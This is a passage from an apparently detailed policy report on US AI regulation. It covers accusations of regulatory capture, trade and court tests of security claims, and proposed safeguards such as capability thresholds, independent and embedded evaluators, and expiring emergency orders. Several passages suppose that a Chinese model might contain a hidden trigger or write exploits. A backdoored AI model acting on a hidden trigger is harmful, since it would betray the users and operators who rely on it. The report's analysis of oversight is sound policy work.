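Most of the experts also didn't think that American AI policy was already captured. The study records the opinions of a small group and can't show how often each channel worked. The public argument is mostly about labs seeking strict rules, but the study suggests that independent experts worried most about something else.

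In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) directly studied one channel, public comments. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited, and compared groups of commenters, controlling for comment length.

Companies' comments cited fewer sources than those of any other group except private individuals, whereas they should have cited the most if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence. Universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as companies did, and about eight times as many research articles. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as companies did. Companies may make assertions and leave their associations to provide the legal support.

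About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, but other groups also cited their own. Thirty-eight commenters, from several kinds of organisation, accounted for 55% of all such citations. When companies cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of capture through public comments alone, but this doesn't rule out capture by other routes. A lab can persuade an official in a meeting without citing anything, and the study didn't measure what officials did with the evidence. Many of the security measures since 2022, including the letter that shut down Fable 5, also never went through public comment.

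### Do officials act because of the labs?

Closed labs have often failed to get what they wanted. The government dropped the diffusion rule after Anthropic asked to keep it, and officials stopped the 2025 draft measures against Chinese models. Congress hasn't passed Anthropic's plan for blocking unsafe releases.

Officials also have their own reasons to act. Members of Congress distrusted Chinese technology long before these labs existed. A governor may want credit for regulating AI without driving companies out of the state. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many on subjects like deepfakes, in which Anthropic has little commercial interest. Sacks's claim that one company was mainly responsible for all this is implausible.

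A company's arguments may have little effect on a rule that cites them. Tran and colleagues describe Love's research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies seem to cite some comments mainly to protect themselves in court. Other research cited in the same paper finds that businesses influence final rules more than other groups do, so the failures don't prove that the labs are powerless.

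The labs came closest to success with their campaign against distillation, since three federal agencies eventually repeated many of the labs' accusations. This doesn't establish capture, because much of the copying was real. But officials took up a problem that the labs had defined, which Wei and colleagues call agenda-setting.

### Do the rules do more harm than good?

Whether the critique holds depends on the rule. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans, which costs little and could reveal a careless developer, so even a modest benefit would justify it. A general ban on Chinese models would impose large costs and fail to stop most attackers. Mandatory testing falls in between. It could stop a dangerous release, but a slow or politically biased tester could do serious damage.

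Dickinson makes the broadest case against new rules, arguing that societies greet each new technology with wonder, then fear, and then laws that entrench incumbents. Dickinson would rather rely on general law, such as liability for harm, which courts adapt to new cases. One advantage of this approach is that a court can't easily write a special rule to suit OpenAI. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, which is tolerable for fraud and defective products but not for a pandemic or for model weights that nobody can recall.

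Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to competition in recent decades. The article predicts that other groups AI threatens, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, will also try to influence an AI regulator. This is a good warning about any new agency, but it also weakens the charge against the labs, because a regulator under pressure from many professions would be harder for one company to control.

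### The critics' own interests

Nvidia, cloud companies and investors in AI startups all profit from cheap open models, so if profit is a reason to doubt Anthropic, it is also a reason to doubt these companies and investors.

Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* turns the accusation on Sacks, a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies. In November 2025 the *New York Times* reported that he still held hundreds of investments with ties to AI while shaping the government's policy. Sacks disputed the article. His position resembles capture more than a company's lobbying from outside does, although holding investments doesn't prove they determined his advice.

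LeCun worked for Meta, then the leading American publisher of open weights, when he made his accusation against Anthropic. But he also condemned the government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). By then he had left Meta, and the action was hurting Anthropic. This suggests that he opposes restrictions on principle, but it doesn't show that he is right about the danger.

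The critics have also had more success than the labs they accuse. Nvidia got permission to sell the H200 to China after months of lobbying, and the White House retreated from a ban on Chinese models after protests from Silicon Valley. The H200 decision is the better candidate for capture, because the retreat was probably good policy and so doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's definition.

### Rivalry with China as a reason not to regulate

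Companies can cite national security to oppose regulation as well as to ask for it. The argument against regulation is that the United States must beat China in AI and regulation slows American companies down, so it is dangerous. Experts in Wei and colleagues' study regularly heard versions of this argument in companies' conversations with policymakers.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the policy "the Regulation Sacrifice" and finds three assumptions behind it: that faster development will give the United States a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development substantially, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the safety the country gives up.

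Abiri's best evidence is that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so any lead from deregulation might disappear quickly. A supporter of the race argument could reply that a small lead makes speed more important. The disagreement is about how valuable a lead of a few months is. It might be decisive if AI soon begins to improve itself rapidly, but that is also when a badly controlled system would be most dangerous.

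The article is weaker on whether rules slow companies down. It argues that good regulation often helps innovation and points to the car industry, where environmental standards encouraged electric cars. But some AI rules would surely cause delays. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a 30-day test before each release would use up about a seventh of that lead. It would delay only the release, since the lab could keep training its next model. A six-month queue of the kind Sacks fears would use up nearly all of the lead. Setting deadlines for testers and giving them enough staff would be a better response to that risk than having no tests.

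Sacks also says that China won't adopt the same constraints. Kahn points out that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, though labelling hardly slows the training of powerful models.

Abiri attributes the popularity of the race argument partly to companies that want to avoid oversight. That may be true, but Abiri is inferring motive from profit, as Sacks does with Anthropic, and both claims need the same proof.

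### Pre-emption and election spending

The race argument has been used most ambitiously against state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. Amodei opposed it publicly, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, supporters tried and failed again, this time to attach similar language to the defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

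The moratorium was a poor security measure because it would have blocked state rules on deepfakes and hiring software, which have almost nothing to do with China. A narrower law could set a federal safety standard for the most advanced models and override only the state rules on those models. Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow fifty different laws, but it concerns cost rather than security.

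The industry has also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that favours light regulation, gets much of its money from Brockman and from Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature and who lost his race.

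The money may not have defeated him, and some of it supported him. But another state legislator could easily conclude that writing such a bill could hurt their political career. In 2024, only four of Wei and colleagues' experts called donations an important channel of influence, and another expected them to become one.

The networks were much less successful in November. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that they had changed tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an interest in saying so.

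### Which versions survive

The claim that closed labs have already captured American AI policy is wrong. The labs haven't obtained the rules that would protect them most, and the government has used its powers against both of them.

Attempted capture is more plausible, especially for OpenAI. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI cited rivalry with China to seek both restrictions on Chinese competitors and relief from state laws. If the government had granted both requests, OpenAI would have faced less competition and fewer rules. This is a better basis for suspicion than anything Anthropic has publicly proposed, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI knowingly put its profits before the public interest. The charge against Anthropic rests mainly on unnamed sources and on the fact that some of the policies it supports would help it.

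The claim about biased information holds up best. Officials depend on companies for evidence about distillation, safeguards and the abilities of unreleased models, and all of those companies have commercial interests. This can distort policy even if nobody has bad intentions. Both sides have supplied such information, Nvidia about smuggling and the closed labs about copying.

Some measures aren't regulatory capture in any useful sense. SB 53, for example, gave incumbents little protection, and most of the large ones didn't want it. Sacks's accusation would be much stronger if, for instance, internal documents showed that a lab chose a safety threshold because it would cover a particular competitor. Disclosing private meetings and draft proposals would make such evidence easier to find, whether it implicated Anthropic, OpenAI or Nvidia.

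## How courts and trade law test a security claim

A company that loses business to a security measure can sue the government or ask its own country to bring a trade complaint, without waiting for leaked documents about who lobbied for the measure. In either case, officials may have to explain themselves, but they don't have to show that the threat is as serious as they claim.

### The security exception in trade law

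Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to discriminate against one another's products. Article XXI of their treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), lets a country break that promise by taking "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a teaching text, quotes the three situations the article covers: nuclear materials, military supplies, and a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

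The words "which it considers" in Article XXI suggest that each country judges its own case. A WTO panel first interpreted them in 2019, when it ruled on Ukraine's complaint that Russia had closed the road and rail routes across their border to goods bound for Kazakhstan. Russia argued that a panel had no jurisdiction once a country invoked Article XXI, according to an edited version of the panel's report (WTO, *Russia*, 2019).

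The panel disagreed and decided for itself that relations between the two countries amounted to an emergency. It left most of the other questions to Russia. Mayer Brown (2019) explains that the country alone decides whether its measure is necessary, provided it acts in good faith, which means the measure must meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility". Russia's restrictions met that requirement.

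A government that wants to protect its own producers could easily pass this test. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an academic critique of the ruling, finds "obvious economic motivations" behind the Russian restrictions. It leaves open whether a panel would demand more in a dispute less closely connected to war.

In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the American tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, which President Trump had imposed on security grounds in 2018. The United States had pointed to a worldwide glut of steel, which the panels found was not an emergency in international relations. Later that month, another panel reached the same conclusion about the situation in Hong Kong, which the United States had cited when it required goods from there to carry a "China" label. A panel might well take a similar view of competition with China over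 AI.

The United States answered that the WTO has no authority to review a country's security decisions, as Russia had argued earlier. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which hasn't had enough members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments, so the rulings never took effect.

Article XX, which covers ordinary reasons for restricting trade, such as health and conservation, is much stricter. A country must show that its measure serves the stated aim and isn't "a disguised restriction on international trade". The Appellate Body applied this test in 1996 to American clean-air rules on petrol. The rules let most domestic refiners measure their petrol against their own past production, but required foreign refiners to meet a fixed standard. The Appellate Body accepted that clean air was a legitimate aim, but the United States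 lost because it had no good reason to treat foreign refiners differently.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models because of their hacking ability would have the same weakness if equally capable American models stayed on the market. Just Security's recommended safety test for all capable models would be much easier to defend. Downloads may fall under the WTO's agreement on services instead, but its exceptions are very similar. A government that expects to lose under Article XX can still invoke Article XXI.

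### Ralls and the right to see the evidence

American judges can suspend a measure, which makes them more useful to a company than a WTO panel. The D.C. Circuit's *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014) established how much of the evidence a company may see. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four windfarm projects in Oregon in and around airspace that the Navy used for training. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments, concluded that the purchase threatened national security, and the President ordered Ralls to sell.

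Ralls had no chance to review or answer the evidence. The law bars courts from reviewing the President's findings in such cases, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. Because the order took away Ralls's property, the Constitution entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The President could still have reached the same decision afterward.

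The Ralls ruling could matter for AI because Commerce's supply-chain rules give a company no right to see the evidence against it. A Chinese lab with property in the United States could use the ruling to demand the unclassified evidence.

### The Pentagon's list in court

Judges have examined the evidence itself most closely in cases about the Pentagon's lists of Chinese military companies. In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia suspended a designation that would have barred Americans from owning shares in the phone maker.

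The Pentagon had relied on a two-page memo that cited two facts about Xiaomi. The company was investing in 5G and AI, and a Chinese ministry had recognised its chief executive as an "Outstanding Builder" of socialism. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award, including a chili sauce maker. The judge pointed out that a phone maker's products would soon be obsolete without 5G and AI, and worried that the Pentagon could use the same reasoning against any Chinese company whose technology had a military use.

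The Pentagon took Xiaomi off the list that May, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the case as a judicial check on abuse of the security rationale. But part of the ruling would no longer help a company like Xiaomi. The judge had read "affiliated with" the Chinese military to require common ownership or control, whereas Congress has defined it for the current list as "in close formal or informal association".

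In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities to that list, including the AI developers Alibaba and Baidu, according to Holland & Knight (2026). It also added WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies. In August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted WuXi AppTec an injunction in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026).

WuXi's shares made up 5.32% of one of a Chinese state aerospace company's investment funds, but the Pentagon thought that the company owned 5.32% of WuXi. WuXi calculated that the fund's stake was worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of WuXi. The Pentagon had also called WuXi a research partner of Chinese universities because its laboratories had a role in drug trials at their hospitals. The judge wrote that the same logic would make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, since it had sponsored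 a similar study. The judge applied an "extremely deferential" standard and still found all three of the Pentagon's reasons faulty.

The drone maker DJI fared worse a week later. Garcia (2026) explained for the D.C. Circuit in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that a finding stands if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks available to such centres. The Pentagon could therefore infer that DJI was receiving state assistance.

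DJI also complained that Volkswagen and Nissan had the same status but weren't on the list. The judges answered that the Pentagon didn't have to look for every similar company before listing one.

DJI did win on one point. The Pentagon had blacked out its entire explanation of how DJI contributes to China's defence industry, and the lower court had relied partly on arguments from the government's lawyers instead. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The lower court can now read the secret explanation and decide whether DJI's lawyers may see any of it.

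Four days later, the D.C. Circuit applied Ralls to the Pentagon's list. *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) held that before listing Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, the Pentagon should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The government argued that advance notice might help companies hide their ties to Beijing. But it couldn't explain how notice would have helped Hesai do that, since Hesai's shares trade publicly and the Pentagon had already listed it once. Hesai remains on the list while the Pentagon reconsiders.

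Alibaba is also still on the list. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*, report that in October Alibaba won an injunction against a related rule that denied Pentagon contracts to companies that shared its lobbyists. Alibaba had dismissed dozens of lobbyists after the listing, so the injunction should at least make it easier for the company to argue its case in Washington.

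### TikTok and emergency powers

President Trump first tried to ban TikTok in August 2020 under IEEPA, the emergency-powers law. Two federal judges blocked the main restrictions that autumn. IEEPA doesn't let the President regulate "informational materials" even indirectly, and the judges thought TikTok's videos qualified. The government said it was banning only business dealings with the company, but the videos couldn't reach anyone without those dealings.

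The 2024 law against TikTok avoided this problem because it didn't rely on IEEPA. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. It then asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to what people said on the app, and whether it restricted much more speech than necessary. The justices accepted that keeping the data of about 170 million Americans from China was such an interest and let Congress choose a forced sale over milder safeguards. They didn't decide whether the fear of Chinese manipulation would have been enough on its own.

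The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) reports that a February 2026 ruling found that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) gives the President no authority to impose tariffs. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*, the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports, which IEEPA gives the President, from the power to tax them, which belongs to Congress. The President therefore can't use IEEPA to put a 10% tariff on a foreign product but can still use it to ban the product, so the ruling wouldn't help a Chinese AI lab much.

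### Export controls and foreign availability

Courts have the least power over export controls. Xiaomi and WuXi won under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from that law. If BIS had put WuXi on the Entity List because of the same misread percentage, WuXi would have had no ordinary way to get a judge to correct the mistake.

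A listed company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared the second kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel made such a claim after BIS listed it in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, arguing that BIS couldn't list a company for human rights abuses. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because BIS hadn't made an error as obvious and extreme as such a claim requires.

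Foreign availability used to be a stronger limit on export controls. A product has foreign availability when buyers can get a comparable one from another country in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. Under a 1979 law, the government generally had to drop a national security control on such a product unless the President decided that security required keeping it. The 2018 Act only states that unilateral controls on widely available products tend to be less effective, and tells officials to consider foreign development when they control certain new technologies.

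In June 2026, Anthropic in effect made a foreign availability argument when it said that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. The Commerce Department had no enforceable duty to respond.

One reasonable argument against giving companies a stronger right to sue is that Nvidia could claim each new Huawei chip made the controls on its own chips pointless, and judges would have to decide whether the chips were comparable. But BIS could publish its own comparison without letting anyone sue over it.

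### Are model weights speech?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of encryption software and academics sued for the right to publish their code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish and study model weights for similar reasons.

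Americans also have a right to receive speech from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the post office from delivering foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. Moonshot, as a foreign company operating abroad, probably has no free-speech rights of its own in an American court, but an American researcher who wants to download Kimi does.

One argument against treating weights as speech is that people can read source code but not weights. Kimi K3 consists of 2.8 trillion numbers that mean nothing to a person until a computer runs them, which makes it seem more like a machine than a book. Courts that treat code as speech also let the government regulate what the code does more freely than what it expresses. A judge could therefore decide that weights are speech and still uphold a restriction aimed at hacking.

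A separate question is whether model weights count as "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts from restriction. The exemption covers any format, and its examples include films, artworks and CD-ROMs. Treasury rules generally limit it to works that already exist, so published weights have a stronger claim to it than a service that produces new answers on request. But the government could argue that Congress meant to protect the exchange of ideas, and that a model that can write exploits is a tool. The TikTok rulings of 2020 don't settle this because they concerned videos made by people.

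### Two measures against Moonshot

Suppose the government puts Moonshot on the Entity List and declares an emergency under IEEPA, which officials considered in the summer of 2026, according to Just Security. Suppose the Treasury then forbids Americans to use or host Kimi K3. The two measures would fare quite differently in court.

| Question | Entity List designation | IEEPA ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who would sue? | Moonshot | Mainly American users and cloud hosts |
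| Could they attack weak evidence? | Hardly, because ordinary review doesn't apply | Yes, in the Treasury's decision, but not in the President's declaration |
| Could Moonshot demand notice and a reply? | Perhaps, if it has property or a presence in the United States | Perhaps, on the same condition |
| Would the exemption for informational materials help? | No | Possibly, and it could end the case |
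| How strong is the free-speech claim? | Weak, since Americans could still download Kimi | Stronger, since they would lose access to it |

The listing would almost certainly survive a legal challenge. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that Moonshot acts against American interests, and the records of Moonshot's traffic to Claude would probably be enough even if a judge could examine them.

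The outcome of a challenge to the ban is harder to predict. A startup that had built its product on Kimi K3 would probably begin by arguing that the model's weights fall under the exemption for informational materials. If the judge agreed, the ban would fail no matter how dangerous the model was.

If the judge disagreed, the government would have to defend the ban on its merits. It couldn't rely on the data argument it used to win the TikTok case, because the startup runs Kimi on American servers. Stopping attackers would also be a poor justification, since they would ignore the ban. The government would do better to argue that Kimi might contain a hidden trigger, because courts accept reasonable predictions about security without requiring an example. The startup could answer that keeping Kimi out of sensitive systems would be enough, but in the TikTok case the justices didn't require the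 least restrictive option.

The outcome might therefore depend more on the definition of "informational materials" than on the evidence about Kimi K3. Even if the government lost on that point, Congress could pass a law naming Moonshot, as it did with ByteDance, and the exemption would no longer matter.

### Thin records and plausible threats

Judges are good at noticing when an agency has misread a document, given no reasons or refused to hear the other side. But an agency can often fix such mistakes and reach the same result. The Pentagon relisted DJI and Hesai in June 2026, while their appeals were pending, and gave some new reasons for listing DJI.

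A court win can also come too late to prevent lost business. WuXi got its injunction in two months, but by then some customers had moved to competitors, and the judge thought they would probably not return. Hesai waited longer, about two and a half years from its first listing, for a ruling that left it on the list.

Courts are much less likely to stop officials who exaggerate a real possibility. Suppose officials privately think there is a 1% chance that Kimi contains a hidden trigger, but write only that it "may" contain one. A judge can't call that statement false, though it is equally true of American models. The Pentagon won one of Anthropic's two lawsuits even though the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than similar models.

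This deference is reasonable because judges can't test a model or run an intelligence service, and wrongly blocking a necessary measure could do great harm. But it means that a court will usually ask whether a threat is plausible, even though a ban may be justified only if the threat is likely. Someone with the skill to estimate that likelihood would have to do so before the case reached a judge.

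## Institutions that keep security policy apart from protectionism

Judges mostly ask whether a threat is plausible, so officials have to estimate how likely and serious it is before issuing an order. In the United States, that job falls largely to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI and hears in private from companies that stand to gain. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration how it judged a model dangerous, which agencies decided, under what law, and what recourse a company had. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that the government had just finished a testing framework but had not disclosed its contents.

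Other industries and countries have tried most of the possible safeguards, and some are in bills before Congress. All of them have drawbacks, and a determined industry could capture any of them.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A capability threshold keeps officials from choosing targets by nationality. They set the level in advance, and the same duties apply to every model that reaches it.

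Two related American bills come close to this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a June discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they introduced a revised version of its rules for advanced models as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Neither bill distinguishes between developers by country of origin.

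The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The duties then increase with the developer's size, measured over three years:

| Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | A public report on each new model, and reports of serious incidents |
| More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published safety plan and a yearly outside audit |
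| More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | A licensed verifier that reports at least every six months |

This mostly answers the objection that testing favours large firms, since small ones escape the expensive duties. But computing power and money are only rough measures of capability. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 far better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without training a new base model. If GLM-5.3's training took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the Act wouldn't apply to it, however well it wrote exploits. Commerce could raise the thresholds as technology changed, but not lower them.

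A better rule would use computing power only to select models for a quick test, then base developers' duties on the result. The government can run open-weight models itself for a few hundred dollars, so a startup wouldn't have to pay for the test. Closed labs could still capture such a rule by arguing for a cutoff score that catches a particular competitor. To prevent this, the agency should set the cutoff and publish its reasons before it tests the models.

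The June draft's definition of danger covered a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own, but not help that it gives to a human hacker. The July bill added help with a "cyber weapon", as long as that help "is not publicly available". The bill also excludes information that people can find outside AI models, but doesn't make clear whether help from another downloadable model counts as publicly available. It therefore only partly accounts for marginal risk.

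### Testers outside trade promotion and industry money

A tester can be biased because its department wants domestic firms to win, or because it depends on the firms it tests. The Great American AI Act would leave the first source of bias in place. CAISI's first listed purpose would be to "ensure continued leadership in the United States" in AI research and evaluation, while measuring and mitigating security risks would be only its fourth. The Commerce Secretary would appoint its director.

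The draft would also lead CAISI to publish more detail about the flaws of open models than those of closed ones. CAISI would need a developer's consent to publish information the developer gave it, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. CAISI could test GLM-5.3's downloaded weights without Z.ai's help and publish everything it found, but it would need Anthropic's permission to reveal much of what it learned about Claude.

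The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, which the Cato Institute thinks would comfortably cover its costs. That is about 3% of what the smallest developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends on AI in a year. CAISI could also charge fees to auditors and large developers. Compulsory fees are safer than donations because a lab can't withhold them if it dislikes a result.

Under both bills, private auditors would do much of the checking. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry resisted the audits and data-sharing duties in the June draft. Developers would hire their own auditors, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. To limit this conflict of interest, the FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to hold a licence and disclose their funding. They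 could lose the licence if models they had approved turned out to be unsafe, and Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. Having the government assign a verifier to each developer would be simpler, and would prevent verifiers from winning business by being lenient.

The Act also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Few organisations might take the work without that protection, but it means a careless verifier risks little more than losing its licence.

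The easiest safeguard is to publish test methods and have others replicate the results. CAISI and Japan's institute have already obtained nearly identical results for GLM-5.2 on a public test. A government would find it hard to exaggerate a foreign model's danger if its allies could run the same test on the same weights.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outsiders can't download a closed model, so officials depend on its developer for evidence about it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab but for someone else, could reduce that dependence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October 2026 the company gave six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools.

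METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms come from Anthropic's announcement, which the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes at length. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

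OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations can publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

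Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short but welcomes it because nobody was forcing OpenAI to let anyone in.

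Removing material from an assessment does less harm when the assessor has the right to describe what is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where it noted otherwise. Readers can't verify this, but a false statement would damage METR's reputation if discovered.

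Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR refuses payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. Gyges's stronger objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. A law like the FRONTIER Act would remove that problem for the largest developers by requiring them to give a verifier access.

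The pilots that Apollo Research and Transluce describe cover the behaviour of OpenAI's own models, and neither would check what OpenAI tells officials about a competitor. An embedded evaluator could check such claims fairly easily. If a lab accused a competitor of distillation, for example, the evaluator could examine the account records and report whether they support the accusation. A lab that wanted officials to act on its evidence would then have a good reason to give the evaluator full access.

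### Separating assessment, remedy and promotion

The Commerce Secretary can currently oversee the testers, choose the restriction and campaign for American AI. Even an honest Secretary might see a threat more readily when the obvious remedy helps American companies. Assigning the three jobs to separate offices would make that harder:

1. One office estimates the danger, explains how sure it is, and doesn't recommend a remedy.
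2. A second office chooses the remedy and has to accept the estimate or explain in writing why it doesn't.
3. The officials who promote industry may comment publicly on the cost but have no vote.

Congress made a similar change in 1974. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a new agency. Critics still accused the new regulator of being too close to the industry, so a separate office does not guarantee independence.

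The FRONTIER Act provides only a partial safeguard against protectionism. It creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints and must consult before issuing an emergency order. But the Secretary doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary also has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published a relevant method, and so could avoid the assessment by not publishing one.

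Separating the people who test a model from those who choose the remedy takes time and staff, and the testers may know things about the model that would help with that choice. They can still answer questions about what each remedy would achieve, as long as their answers go into the record.

### Who asked for the measure

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the government's testing framework in July and submitted edits, according to a Politico report that Gioino cites. A White House official said many other companies were also involved. Nobody outside the process could tell whether an edit made the framework safer or disadvantaged a competitor.

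A public register would help by listing, for each security measure, the companies that asked for it or supplied evidence, the remedy they wanted, and what they stood to gain. The White House office that reviews federal regulations has kept a log of its meetings with outsiders since 1993. But that log covers draft regulations, so it would not have included the conversations before Commerce's private letter to Anthropic.

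Some companies might not report a real danger if their name would appear next to the warning. Amazon, for example, might not want customers to know that it had reported a partner's product. The register could therefore wait 30 days before publishing entries, and withhold technical details until someone had fixed the flaw. Companies could also conceal their role by submitting warnings through trade associations and think tanks, so the register should name whoever paid for a submission.

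### A secret record that someone can challenge

Officials can't always publish their best evidence, because it may reveal a spy or an undisclosed software flaw. But if the accused company never sees the evidence, nobody with a reason to look for mistakes will check it. When the Pentagon misread WuXi's 5.32% shareholding, the company noticed the error at once.

The government could write a public explanation with a classified annex, and let a lawyer with a security clearance challenge the annex for the company. Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, in immigration and security cases since the late 1990s. A special advocate generally can't discuss the case with the client after reading the secret material, and several have complained that this prevents a proper defence. So the government should also tell the company the gist of the accusation. An advocate can do little with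 only a suspicion of "links to the military", but the company might easily disprove a claim about a particular contract.

Officials could abuse this system by classifying too much or by choosing timid lawyers as advocates. A judge should appoint the advocates and be able to order the release of anything that isn't really secret.

The FRONTIER Act would give a developer all the information behind an emergency order at its hearing. The text makes no exception for secrets, although it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. Intelligence agencies would probably resist disclosure or keep their evidence out of the file, so an advocate with a security clearance might see more in practice.

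### Fast orders that expire

Ordinary procedure is too slow for a model that might help someone attack a hospital tomorrow. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act first and justify the order afterwards, within these limits:

- A first order takes effect immediately and lapses after 45 days at most.
- The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 more to hold it and decide. Commerce must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
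- A final order lasts 90 days. Commerce must publish it, with any necessary redactions, and can renew it only after a new finding based on current facts.

Under these rules, Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 would have had to describe the risk from Fable 5, explain why there was no time for notice, and state what would end the order. But Anthropic's models could have been offline for longer than they were, because no court may suspend a first order unless the developer challenges the law itself as unconstitutional. The Secretary's department also conducts the hearing. A worldwide shutdown should need a judge's approval to continue beyond a week or two.

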